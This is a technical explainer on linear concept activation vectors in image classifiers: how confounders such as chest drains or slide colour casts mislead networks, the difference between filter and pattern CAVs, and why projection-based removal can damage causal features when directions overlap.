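# Linear concept activation vectors for isolating a confounder, and their entanglement with causal features

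## Confounders, latent space and concept directions

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that represents a feature people can name, such as stripes, a beard or a watermark. Researchers estimate the direction from two sets of examples, one with the feature and one without. They first used CAVs to measure how strongly a network's output depends on a feature, and later also to stop the output from depending on an unwanted feature. The second use requires a direction that isolates the unwanted feature from everything else in the examples, which is difficult when that feature usually appears together with features the output should depend on.

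A *confounder* is an unwanted feature that accompanies the class label in the data, although the label should not depend on it. A *causal feature* is one the label should depend on, such as cancerous changes in the tissue on a microscope slide. This usage is looser than in causal inference, where a confounder is a common cause of two variables. Research communities also use different names for the same phenomenon. The benchmark study *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists shortcuts, spurious correlations and Clever Hans behaviour. Clever Hans was a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

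### How a classifier comes to rely on a confounder

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on an X-ray, so many X-rays of the condition also show its treatment. A network that learns to find drains will therefore get most of the labels right. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist on the team reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no drain. The team then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a visible drain in 80% of them.

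They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing yields 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network therefore did worse on the patients who most need the diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually benign.

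Ordinary training does not prevent this. It adjusts the network to lower the average error on the training images, so it does not distinguish between two features that lower the error equally well, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. The confounder may even have an advantage, because networks tend to settle on features that are easy to fit. Delzer and Bender (2026) call this tendency simplicity bias in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

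An ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem either. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so the drain accompanies the disease there too, and patients with drains dominate the average. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, exposed the failure by splitting their test images according to whether drain and disease agreed. They trained a network on X-rays in which three quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The AUC was 0.995 where drain and disease agreed (both present or both absent), but 0.226 where they disagreed, which is far worse than guessing. In roughly 77 of 100 pairs from the second group, the network gave a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax a higher score than a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain.

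A confounder can be the hospital where an X-ray was taken, rather than an object in the image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and the other in 1.2%. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the joint data from the first two systems. Another network they trained identified the hospital system from the image in more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sources. Zech and colleagues could not rule out other differences between the sites, but their results show how testing on the hospitals used in training can overstate what a network has learned about a disease.

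### Activations, directions and projections

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, called the layer's *activations*. If a layer produces *m* numbers, its activations for one image are a point in an *m*-dimensional space, called the layer's *latent space*.

Cutting the network after a chosen layer gives two parts. The *feature extractor* g turns an image x into activations z = g(x), and the *head* h turns those activations into class scores, so the whole network is f(x) = h(g(x)). The cut is often just before the final layer, because later layers tend to represent more abstract features.

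This division helps to locate the fault. Fel and colleagues kept a pretrained feature extractor for chest X-rays fixed and trained only a linear head to recognise pneumothorax. When every training image with the disease showed a drain and no other image did, accuracy fell to 33.3% in the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain. The same kind of head, trained on balanced data, reached 56.0%. The test set held only 25 patients per combination, so the exact percentages are rough, but with the extractor fixed the gap can only come from the head. Kina and Petersen came to a similar view by another route. They left their trained network untouched and adjusted only its final scores, separately for images with and without a drain. The AUC on the images where drain and disease disagreed rose from 0.226 to 0.73, while on the others it dropped from 0.995 to 0.73. Information about the disease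 had evidently survived inside the network. (Their adjustment needs to know, for each new patient, whether a drain is present.)

A latent space can also encode a confounder that the classifier head ignores. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports that, in a test of 20 large pretrained pathology networks, several arranged tissue images more by medical centre than by biology. It cautions that a classifier may not rely on the medical centre even when the centre can be predicted from the activations.

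A *direction* in latent space is a vector v with *m* components. Only its orientation matters, so it can be scaled to length 1. Adding a watermark to a picture and changing nothing else shifts the activations, and the average of that shift over many pictures is the watermark's *true direction*. Two operations on vectors recur throughout the subject, and both use the dot product u · v, which multiplies the vectors component by component and sums the results.

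*Cosine similarity* measures how far two directions agree, regardless of length:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) use it in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* to measure *entanglement*, the overlap between the directions of different features.

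*Projection* gives the part of an activation z that lies along a direction v. If v has length 1, the coordinate of z along v is z · v, and the component of z along v is the vector (z · v)v. Subtracting this component leaves z − (z · v)v, an activation whose coordinate along v is zero.

In a toy latent space with two dimensions, the first coordinate rises with cancerous changes in the tissue and the second with a colour cast from the laboratory's equipment. An image with activations (3, 2) has a coordinate of 2 along the direction of the colour cast, (0, 1). Subtracting that component leaves (3, 0), which removes the colour cast and keeps the evidence of cancer intact.

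### From measuring a concept to removing it

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced CAVs to explain a trained network using human concepts. The usual explanations then were heat maps that marked the important pixels of one picture. A user who wanted to know whether a network uses stripes to recognize zebras had to look at many maps and guess. With CAVs, the user instead collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier is trained to separate the network's activations for the two sets, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the direction v for "striped".

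The sensitivity of class k to the concept, for an image with activations z, is then the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move a little way along v:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [hₖ(z + εv) − hₖ(z)] / ε = ∇hₖ(z) · v

Here hₖ is the head's score for class k and ∇hₖ is its gradient. A positive value means a little more "stripedness" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score (for Testing with CAVs) is the share of zebra pictures with a positive value. Even two random sets of pictures yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5.

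One of their checks already involved something close to a confounder. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied how often the caption matched the picture, and trained a network on each version. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each had relied on the text, and the TCAV scores closely followed that result.

They also examined a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. It often rated grade 1 as grade 2, and the scores showed that its grade 1 decisions were sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The doctor who advised them said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight, which the scores alone could not do. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) provided a way to make this kind of correction in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They used a confounder's CAV to suppress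 the confounder's influence on a trained network, in a family of methods named Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC).

The accuracy of a concept direction matters more when it is used for correction. Kim and colleagues found that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have directions that are far from orthogonal, which they considered natural and even useful for comparisons. But suppressing a confounder's direction can also suppress any feature that overlaps with it.

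### Four groups and a running example

Each image has two labels. The *class label* t, which the network should predict, is 0 for class A and 1 for class B. The *confounder label* q is 0 if the confounder is absent and 1 if it is present. Images that share both labels form a *group*. The four groups are A−, A+, B− and B+, where the sign shows whether the confounder is absent (−) or present (+). The running example uses proportions from Delzer and Bender, who compared correction methods on training sets of 800 images.

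| Group | Class label t | Confounder label q | Share of data | Training images | Accuracy if the network uses only the confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A− | 0 | 0 | 49% | 392 | 100% |
| A+ | 0 | 1 | 1% | 8 | 0% |
| B− | 1 | 0 | 1% | 8 | 0% |
| B+ | 1 | 1 | 49% | 392 | 100% |

A+ and B− are the *minority groups*, which break the usual pairing of class and confounder. For example, class A could be healthy tissue, class B tissue with breast cancer metastases, and the confounder a purple colour cast on slides from one of two hospitals. Such data could arise if that hospital specialised in treating cancer and the other mainly did preventive examinations.

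A network that ignored the tissue and answered "cancer" for every purple slide would classify 784 of the 800 images correctly, an accuracy of 98%. Its reliance on color would show up in two other measures. *Average group accuracy* is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, here 50%. *Worst group accuracy* is the lowest of the four, here 0%.

Real networks come close to this simplified case. Delzer and Bender trained one on tissue slides from two hospitals in these proportions. It correctly classified 99.0% of the validation images, which had the same pairing of hospital and disease. On a test set with equal groups, its average group accuracy was 55.3% and its worst group accuracy was 9.2%. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either, because the network had fitted all the training images, including the 16 exceptions.

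Correcting such a network with a CAV requires the direction of the colour cast. This direction should capture only the confounder, but it comes from examples that also differ in other ways. Of the 400 training images with the purple cast, 392 show cancer, compared with 8 of the 400 without it. Comparing the two sets therefore contrasts cancerous with healthy tissue almost as much as purple with pink slides. Comparing only images in class A holds the diagnosis constant, but just eight of them have the purple cast, and those eight may share other peculiarities by chance.

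Directions estimated from real pictures do pick up features that occur alongside the concept. Erogullari and colleagues found that the directions for "beard" and "necktie" overlap in a network trained on photographs of celebrities, where both appear mostly on men. Taking the difference between the average activations of the two sets can still pick up these features. Fel and colleagues note that this difference recovers the concept's direction when the change in activations follows a fixed direction and other factors are controlled.

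Suppose that, in the toy latent space, the estimated direction for the colour cast is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Its cosine similarity with the true direction is 0.8, which may seem high, but its cosine similarity with the direction of the cancerous changes is 0.6. The image with activations (3, 2) has the coordinate 3.4 along this estimate, and subtracting that component leaves (0.96, −0.72). This removes about two thirds of the evidence of cancer and reverses the sign of the colour cast instead of eliminating it.

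## Computing a concept direction from labelled examples

The estimate (0.6, 0.8) in the toy latent space mixed the colour cast with the evidence of cancer. Such errors can come from the example images or from the calculation that turns them into a direction. Researchers mostly use one of two calculations. A *filter CAV* is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. A *pattern CAV* describes how the activations change with the concept label. For a yes/no label, it is the difference between the average activations of the two example sets. Filter and pattern CAVs can point in quite different directions, even with unlimited examples.

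### From images to activations

Both calculations require a choice of layer. Kim and colleagues compared layers by training a concept classifier on each one and testing it on new images. Accuracy rose towards the later layers for abstract concepts such as people and objects, but was high throughout the network for colours. A test like this might rule out the early layers for a chest drain, but it would hardly help in choosing a layer for a purple colour cast, which a classifier could probably detect at any layer.

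Erogullari and colleagues describe the penultimate layer as the common choice but used the last convolutional layer. A late layer doesn't guarantee a good direction, however. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) estimated a "dog" direction in ResNet50, an image classifier whose 1,000 classes include 117 dog breeds, and computed the direction's TCAV score for every class. In most layers the scores were higher for dog breeds than for other classes, but several late layers showed no marked difference. Because concepts usually become easier to separate in later layers, the researchers attributed this to badly aligned directions.

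The next step is to run the two sets of examples through the network and record the chosen layer's activations. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures of each concept, collected with an image search engine, to show that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used 50 pictures with each concept and 50 without it. The contrasting pictures can be random or show related concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures when the concept is stripes. For a confounder, the training data often contain both sets. In the running example, these are the 400 purple and 400 pink slides, whose diagnoses also differ.

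A convolutional layer computes the same features at many positions in the image, so there is a choice of how to turn its activations into a vector. A late layer of ResNet50, for example, has 2,048 channels (one per feature) on a 7 × 7 grid of positions. Kim and colleagues flattened such layers into one long vector, which would have 100,352 components in this case. The alternative is to *pool* each channel, usually by averaging it over all positions, which leaves 2,048 components.

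With flattened activations, the same feature can have a different weight in each part of the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that a direction computed this way needs more examples to capture a concept that can appear anywhere, and that its extra components give it more chances to fit accidental regularities. Their flattened direction for "building" often responded to the upper corners of a picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Pooled directions did this much less. For a pattern CAV, pooling the activations before computing the vector gives the same result as pooling the finished vector, because averaging is linear.

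Pooling suits a colour cast, which covers the whole slide. A timestamp that always appears in the same corner is harder to capture, because pooling discards position, which helps distinguish the timestamp from other text or bright edges.

After fitting a vector h by either calculation, researchers usually divide it by its length to obtain v = h/‖h‖. They also need a convention for its sign. If q = 1 means "present", the vector points from absence to presence. Some confounders, such as background colour or object size, have no natural "present" side, so Delzer and Bender assign their labels arbitrarily. Reversing the sign would turn a TCAV score of 0.8 into 0.2, but it would not affect a projection, because v occurs twice in (z · v)v and the sign changes cancel.

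### Filter CAVs

A linear classifier computes a score w · z + b from the activations z, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that the score is high for examples with the concept and low for examples without it. The filter CAV is w, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two predictions.

Classifiers differ in the loss they use to measure fit. In the table, s is the concept label recoded as +1 for "present" and −1 for "absent". Training minimises the average loss over all examples, usually plus a *regularisation* penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

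| Classifier | Loss for one example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | (s − w · z − b)² | Pulls every score towards +1 or −1 |
| Logistic regression | log(1 + exp(−s(w · z + b))) | Pushes scores away from the boundary, with diminishing returns |
| Support vector machine | max(0, 1 − s(w · z + b)) | Ignores examples that are already well clear of the boundary |

All three losses reward separation of the two sets, but none includes a term for how closely w matches the change the concept causes in the activations.

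When there are more activations than examples, many different weight vectors may separate the sets perfectly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this for all 148 concepts they tested. Logistic regression without regularisation then has no best solution, because larger weights always lower the loss further, and the direction of w can depend on the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, as a support vector machine does. Adam, a variant with adaptive step sizes, led to noticeably different weights. Two teams with the same images and loss could therefore get different filter CAVs if they used different training algorithms.

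### Pattern CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed reversing the regression. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict the activations from the label. They look for the vector h and constant vector b that minimise

Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − qᵢh − b‖²

where the sum runs over all examples i. Each component of h appears only in the terms for its own activation, so the problem splits into separate regressions with a single predictor, q. The slope of such a regression is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor. Together, the slopes form the pattern CAV:

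h = cov(z, q) / var(q)

For a yes/no label, this is the difference between the two sets' means. Let p be the share of examples with the concept, μ₁ their mean activation and μ₀ the mean activation of the rest. The mean label is then p, its variance is p(1 − p), and the mean activation over all examples is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀. The covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means:

cov(z, q) = pμ₁ − p[pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀] = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

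Dividing by p(1 − p) leaves h = μ₁ − μ₀. Labels of −1 and +1 would give a vector in the same direction but half as long.

The calculation requires no choice of regularisation strength or training algorithm. Before normalisation, the length of h is the distance between the average activations with and without the concept, whereas the length of a filter has no such interpretation.

### Why classifier weights respond to unrelated signals

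The distinction between filters and patterns comes from brain research. Researchers in that field commonly trained classifiers to recognise mental states from many sensors at once, then took large weights as a sign that the corresponding parts of the brain were involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) addressed this practice in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

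Their simplest counterexample has two sensors. The first records the brain signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The second sensor has as much weight as the first, although the brain signal never reaches it. The pattern, (1, 0), correctly shows where the signal appears.

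Haufe and colleagues call the heartbeat a *distractor*. In a neural network's latent space, a distractor can be any variation in the activations that is unrelated to the concept, such as lighting, the size of an object or random noise. A filter has to both amplify the concept and suppress the distractors. If it only had to amplify the concept, the pattern would be the best choice of weights. To suppress the distractors, the weights must also be as nearly perpendicular as possible to the strongest ones, which usually turns the filter away from the pattern. It is therefore impossible to tell from the weights alone whether a particular weight amplifies the concept or suppresses a distractor.

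The same paper gives a formula for converting a filter into a pattern:

h = Σ_z w / var(w · z)

Here Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how each pair of components varies together. The product Σ_z w is the covariance between each component of the activations and the classifier's score. A filter is certain to be parallel to its pattern only if the activations vary equally in every direction, which is rare in practice.

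Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data, for which they knew the true pattern. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements from 64 sensors. The signal made up 10% of the measurements, a distractor 60% and other noise 30%. The resulting patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. The filters' correlations were only 0.44 without regularisation and at most 0.76 with it, and they varied more between datasets. The filters also had large weights in one corner of the sensor grid that contained a distractor but no signal.

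The simulation also shows why the formula uses covariance. When Haufe and colleagues replaced it with the correlation coefficient, which divides by each sensor's overall variability, agreement with the true pattern fell to 0.87. The division made the signal look weaker at sensors where the distractor was strong, although it was just as large there as elsewhere.

These results concern distractors that are independent of the concept. A signal that tends to occur with the concept also appears in the pattern, and Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the two.

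### An example in two dimensions

A small calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a watermark shifts an image's activations in a two-dimensional latent space by (1, 0). The activations of all images also have noise with variance 1 in every direction. A distractor unrelated to the watermark, such as differences in exposure, adds variance 9 along the direction (1, −1)/√2, so it raises one coordinate whenever it lowers the other.

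The distractor averages out when there are many examples, so the means of the two sets differ by (1, 0). This difference is the pattern CAV, and it matches the true direction.

The filter also depends on the covariance matrix Σ within each set. Half of the distractor's variance falls on each coordinate, so each has a variance of 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, and the covariance between them is −4.5. If the noise is normally distributed, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ has the value 0.55 on its diagonal and 0.45 elsewhere, which gives

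w ∝ Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (0.55, 0.45)

The angle between this vector and the true direction is arctan(0.45/0.55), or about 39 degrees, and their cosine similarity is 0.77.

The second coordinate receives weight because it helps to cancel the distractor. If the weight of the first coordinate is fixed at 1 and the other weight is w₂, the average scores of the two sets differ by 1 for any w₂, because the watermark doesn't affect the second coordinate. But the variance of the scores within each set is 5.5 − 9w₂ + 5.5w₂², which depends on w₂. Using only the first coordinate (w₂ = 0) gives a variance of 5.5, while w₂ = 1 cancels the distractor completely and reduces the variance to 2. The minimum, about 1.8, is at w₂ = 0.82 (the ratio of 0.45 to 0.55), slightly below 1 because the second coordinate also adds noise of its own.

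The filter therefore detects the watermark better than the pattern does, with an AUC of 0.70 compared with 0.62. But it is a wrong description of how the watermark changes the activations, since nearly half of its total weight is on a coordinate that the watermark never changes. If that coordinate also held evidence of cancer, removing the filter's component would damage that evidence, even if cancer and watermarks were unrelated in the data.

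Pahde and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. If two weight vectors separate the sets' average scores equally well, logistic regression favours the one whose scores vary less within the sets. A support vector machine does the same, given enough examples. In their two-dimensional setting, the filter diverges from the true direction unless the distractor is exactly parallel or perpendicular to that direction.

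### Feature scaling and regularisation

Filters are also sensitive to the scale of the activations, which can differ widely within a layer. Suppose every value of the first coordinate in the example were ten times as large. The watermark would then shift the activations by (10, 0), and the pattern would also become (10, 0). The filter would become (0.055, 0.45), because a coordinate with larger values needs a smaller weight to contribute equally to the score. The classifier would make the same predictions, but its weights would now point 83 degrees away from the true direction.

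Pahde and colleagues showed that this holds for any unregularised logistic regression: multiplying one activation by γ divides its weight by γ, whereas the pattern's component grows by the factor γ, as the true shift does. Rescaling all activations to a similar range before fitting reduces the problem, but they note that researchers commonly omit this step. In their experiments it brought the filters closer to the true direction, though not as close as the patterns. (A pattern computed from rescaled activations needs converting back to the original scale before use on the original activations.)

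Regularisation can pull a filter towards the pattern. With the penalty λ‖w‖², the ridge regression filter is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the term λI outweighs Σ, and the direction approaches μ₁ − μ₀. With the original scale and unlimited examples, the two-dimensional example gives these values:

| Direction | Angle to the true direction | AUC for detecting the watermark |
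|---|---|---|
| Ridge filter, λ = 0 | 39° | 0.70 |
| Ridge filter, λ = 1 | 35° | 0.70 |
| Ridge filter, λ = 10 | 16° | 0.65 |
| Ridge filter, λ = 100 | 2° | 0.62 |
| Pattern | 0° | 0.62 |

Researchers usually choose λ by testing how well the classifier performs on new examples. Here, that would select a small λ and one of the least accurate directions. The simulation by Haufe and colleagues, who chose λ this way, is consistent with this. The penalty on squared weights raised the filter's correlation with the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76, which was still below the correlation for the patterns.

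Penalizing the sum of the absolute weights instead sets many weights to exactly zero. This did not ensure a clean direction in the simulation, where the filter reached only 0.65. Haufe and colleagues point out that a filter with few non-zero weights can still extract a signal present in many sensors, and that extracting a signal present in only one sensor may require many non-zero weights.

### Alignment with the true direction in trained networks

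In a real network, the true direction is usually unknown, so Pahde and colleagues added their own concepts to images. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. In a set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, they brightened 20% of the images from one of five age groups. In FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, they defined each of ten classes by one beak or wing and chose the other parts at random, so the defining part was a causal feature rather than a confounder.

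They trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 image classifiers on each dataset. To measure alignment, they fed the networks pairs of images that differed only in the concept and calculated the shift in activations for each pair. They made the bird pairs by replacing the defining part with a random one. They then averaged the cosine similarities between the CAV and these shifts. Since the shifts vary from image to image, even a perfect estimate of the average shift would usually score below 1. The comparison between filters and patterns is still fair because this limit applies to both.

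In VGG16, the pattern CAV was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's filter in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. Pahde and colleagues plotted the similarities layer by layer and gave no summary figures. The trend was the same in the other two networks, and when the pattern CAV was compared with filters from logistic, ridge and lasso regression (which penalises absolute weights). However, the filters were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as the theory predicts.

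To see what the directions had captured, they also looked at the largest components of each timestamp CAV. In the pattern CAV, these mostly belonged to neurons that responded to the timestamp, while in the filter CAV some belonged to neurons that responded to other things.

These differences can change the conclusions of a concept test. Each class of bird had only one reliable feature, so the networks had to use it, and its TCAV score should have been far from the neutral value of 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible with patterns, but understated the networks' dependence on the feature with filters. In ResNet18, all the methods gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible. Patterns also led to better corrections in most of the cases that Pahde and colleagues tested.

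Fel and colleagues also found that a difference of means worked better than the classifier-based directions they tried, using a different kind of correction. They wanted a network to ignore the background in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They computed the difference from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so only the background differed within each pair.

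The advantage may be smaller in other settings. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues were surprised by how similar the patterns and logistic regression filters were for their 148 concepts in ResNet50, and visualisations of the two were typically indistinguishable. This may be because they had only 100 examples for a very large number of activations, too few for a classifier to learn which distractors to cancel. Both directions can also be wrong even when they agree closely. If most pictures of cars also show roads, both methods can include roads in the direction for cars.

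### Separation as a measure of quality

Many studies evaluate a CAV by how accurately it separates new examples with the concept from new examples without it. The evidence above suggests that this accuracy is a poor measure of whether the CAV points in the right direction, because filters separated the examples more accurately but were less closely aligned with the concept.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed the problem in another way. For each concept, they trained an ordinary classifier and collected 50 pictures that it wrongly marked as containing the concept. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish these false positives from other pictures without the concept, so its training set contained no example of the concept. It still recognised the concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier. The two classifiers' directions had an average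 cosine similarity of 0.62, whereas the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two things found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Much of the ordinary classifier's accuracy must have come from features that merely accompany the concept.

This matters for methods that use separation to monitor quality. Erogullari and colleagues, for example, adjust several CAVs at once to make them closer to orthogonal, and use the AUC as a proxy for whether each one still points in the right direction. A sharp fall in the AUC would be a warning that the concept has been lost, but a stable AUC does not establish that the direction is accurate. Pairs of images with and without an inserted confounder provide a more direct test, as long as the confounder can be inserted realistically, as a timestamp can.

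### When a filter is the better choice

A filter is better for deciding whether a concept is present. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a device that lets paralysed patients communicate through their brain activity. The device has to recognise the patient's intention as reliably as possible, but its weights don't need to show where in the brain the signal arises. A pattern is needed when the location matters, as it does for a surgeon deciding where to cut.

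Pahde and colleagues make the same distinction for neural networks. They recommend filters for *concept bottleneck models* built on a trained network. These models score each of several concepts and then predict the class from the scores. The final linear classifier can compensate for somewhat inaccurate directions, but it needs scores that separate the examples well. Searching a large collection for images with a watermark also depends on such scores. Removing the watermark's influence from the activations instead requires the direction in which the watermark shifts them, and the pattern is a better starting point for finding that direction.

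## The assumption of one straight direction, orthogonal to the causal features

When two example sets differ only in a watermark, a pattern CAV recovers the average shift that the watermark causes in the activations. Removing the watermark by projection also requires that the shift have much the same direction in every image, and that this direction carry no evidence for the correct class. Both conditions depend on how the network represents the features, so a careful estimate cannot guarantee them.

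### The additive model

The reasoning behind projection amounts to a simple model of the activations:

z = b + qv + cu + ε

Here b is a baseline shared by all images, q is the confounder label (0 or 1) and v is the shift the confounder causes. The number c is the amount of the causal feature in the image, and u is the shift that one unit of it causes. The last term, ε, covers everything else that varies between images. The length ‖v‖ is the size of the confounder's shift, and v̂ = v/‖v‖ is v scaled to length 1. In the toy latent space, the purple slide with activations (3, 2) has b = (0, 0), c = 3, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2).

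The model combines three assumptions, and a network can satisfy some without the others. *Constant shift* means the confounder adds the same vector to every image. *Single direction* means the coordinate along v contains all the information the activations contain about the confounder. *Orthogonality* means v · u = 0, so the causal feature has no effect on this coordinate.

High classification accuracy does not show that a feature shifts every image's activations by the same vector. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes three properties that researchers call linear: a linear classifier can separate images with and without a feature, the feature shifts activations in the same direction but by different amounts, or it shifts them all by the same vector. Projection needs the shifts to share a direction but not a length, because it subtracts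 each image's component along that direction, whatever its size.

Orthogonality has a consequence that is easy to check. The coordinate of an image along the confounder's direction is

z · v̂ = b · v̂ + q‖v‖ + c(u · v̂) + ε · v̂

A clean image, one without the confounder, has q = 0. If the causal feature and all other variation are orthogonal to v, the last two terms are zero and every clean image has the same coordinate, b · v̂. Otherwise the clean images spread out. If c and ε are uncorrelated, the variance of their coordinates is

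(u · v̂)² var(c) + var(ε · v̂)

Some spread is therefore weak evidence of a problem, because the second term can be harmless variation. A difference between clean images of two classes is more informative. If ε averages out, this difference equals u · v̂ times the difference in the classes' average c.

### A test on clean images

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) checked this consequence in two ResNet18 networks. One distinguished two classes of computer-generated birds from FunnyBirds. In a third of the class 0 training images, they placed a green box near the bird and changed the label to class 1, making the box a *backdoor*, a planted feature that triggers a particular answer. The other network classified skin lesions in ISIC2019, where bright reflections tend to accompany one of the benign classes.

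They computed the directions from controlled images rather than from the datasets' existing examples. For the green box, they rendered 1,000 birds with and without it. For the reflections, they cut reflections out of existing photographs and pasted them onto 1,000 clean ones. They then compared the coordinates of 500 randomly chosen clean images with those of the images with the confounder.

The clean bird images varied considerably along the green-box direction, and those of class 1, the backdoor's target, had notably high coordinates. In the skin network, clean photographs with pale skin or white patches had high coordinates along the reflection direction. The directions for reflections, band-aids and pen marks were also not orthogonal to the average directions of the lesion classes.

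The two images in each pair showed the same bird or lesion, so an unrepresentative example set does not explain these overlaps. The bird result may have another explanation, because the box sometimes hid the beak and the measured shift therefore included the loss of a beak. Bareeva and colleagues expected the large number of pairs to reduce this effect, but averaging does not remove something that happens in many of the pairs. All the birds used for this direction belonged to class 0, so hiding their beaks could remove evidence for class 0 and tilt the direction towards class 1. This explanation applies less to the skin result, because the reflections were placed at the side of the image.

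Another of their experiments shows how large the overlap can be. They added up to ten kinds of background object to half of the images of one bird class, class 0, and trained EfficientNet-B0 to recognise ten classes. The cosine similarities between the objects' directions and the classes' average directions ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. The highest was for class 2, whose training images contained none of these objects, and half of the objects had negative similarities with class 0, the class they were added to. The overlap therefore did not simply reproduce the pairing in the data, but it was strong enough for projection to harm accuracy on clean images.

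### Why directions overlap

Some overlap may follow from the task. The backdoored network had to give the same answer for green boxes and for class 1 birds, so late activations that represent evidence for class 1 would respond to both. Reflections and white patches of skin look alike, which may also cause overlap.

Feature directions may also fail to be orthogonal because the latent space has too few dimensions. A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually orthogonal directions, but a network may represent more than m features by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement known as *superposition*. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition when each feature's direction has a non-zero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and some decoder can still recover every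 feature's value to a chosen accuracy.

Superposition concerns directions rather than individual neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of two features whose directions are orthogonal to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, so every neuron responds to both features. A neuron's response to both watermarks and tumours therefore does not prove that projection will damage the evidence for tumours.

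Features that occur together have a further reason to overlap. Suppose the activations are a sum of features with values fⱼ and directions wⱼ. Reading feature i along its own direction gives

wᵢ · z = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features. Earlier toy models treated this sum as interference that a network should keep small, which favours directions that are close to orthogonal. Prieto and colleagues showed that interference can be useful if the features are correlated. When feature j usually accompanies feature i, its contribution usually pushes the reading in the right direction.

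In one experiment, autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, learned to encode which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" aligned, and the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". No two months had orthogonal directions, yet a linear decoder could explain 98% of the variance in the months' values. A network can therefore distinguish features whose directions overlap, but removing one of those directions causes problems if the rest of the network is left unchanged.

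The overlap was strongest when the autoencoders had few dimensions or when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay favors overlap because giving d features their own directions takes a total squared weight of about d, while having them share m dimensions can take as little as m. With more dimensions, the months became nearly orthogonal, but the Roman numerals still overlapped.

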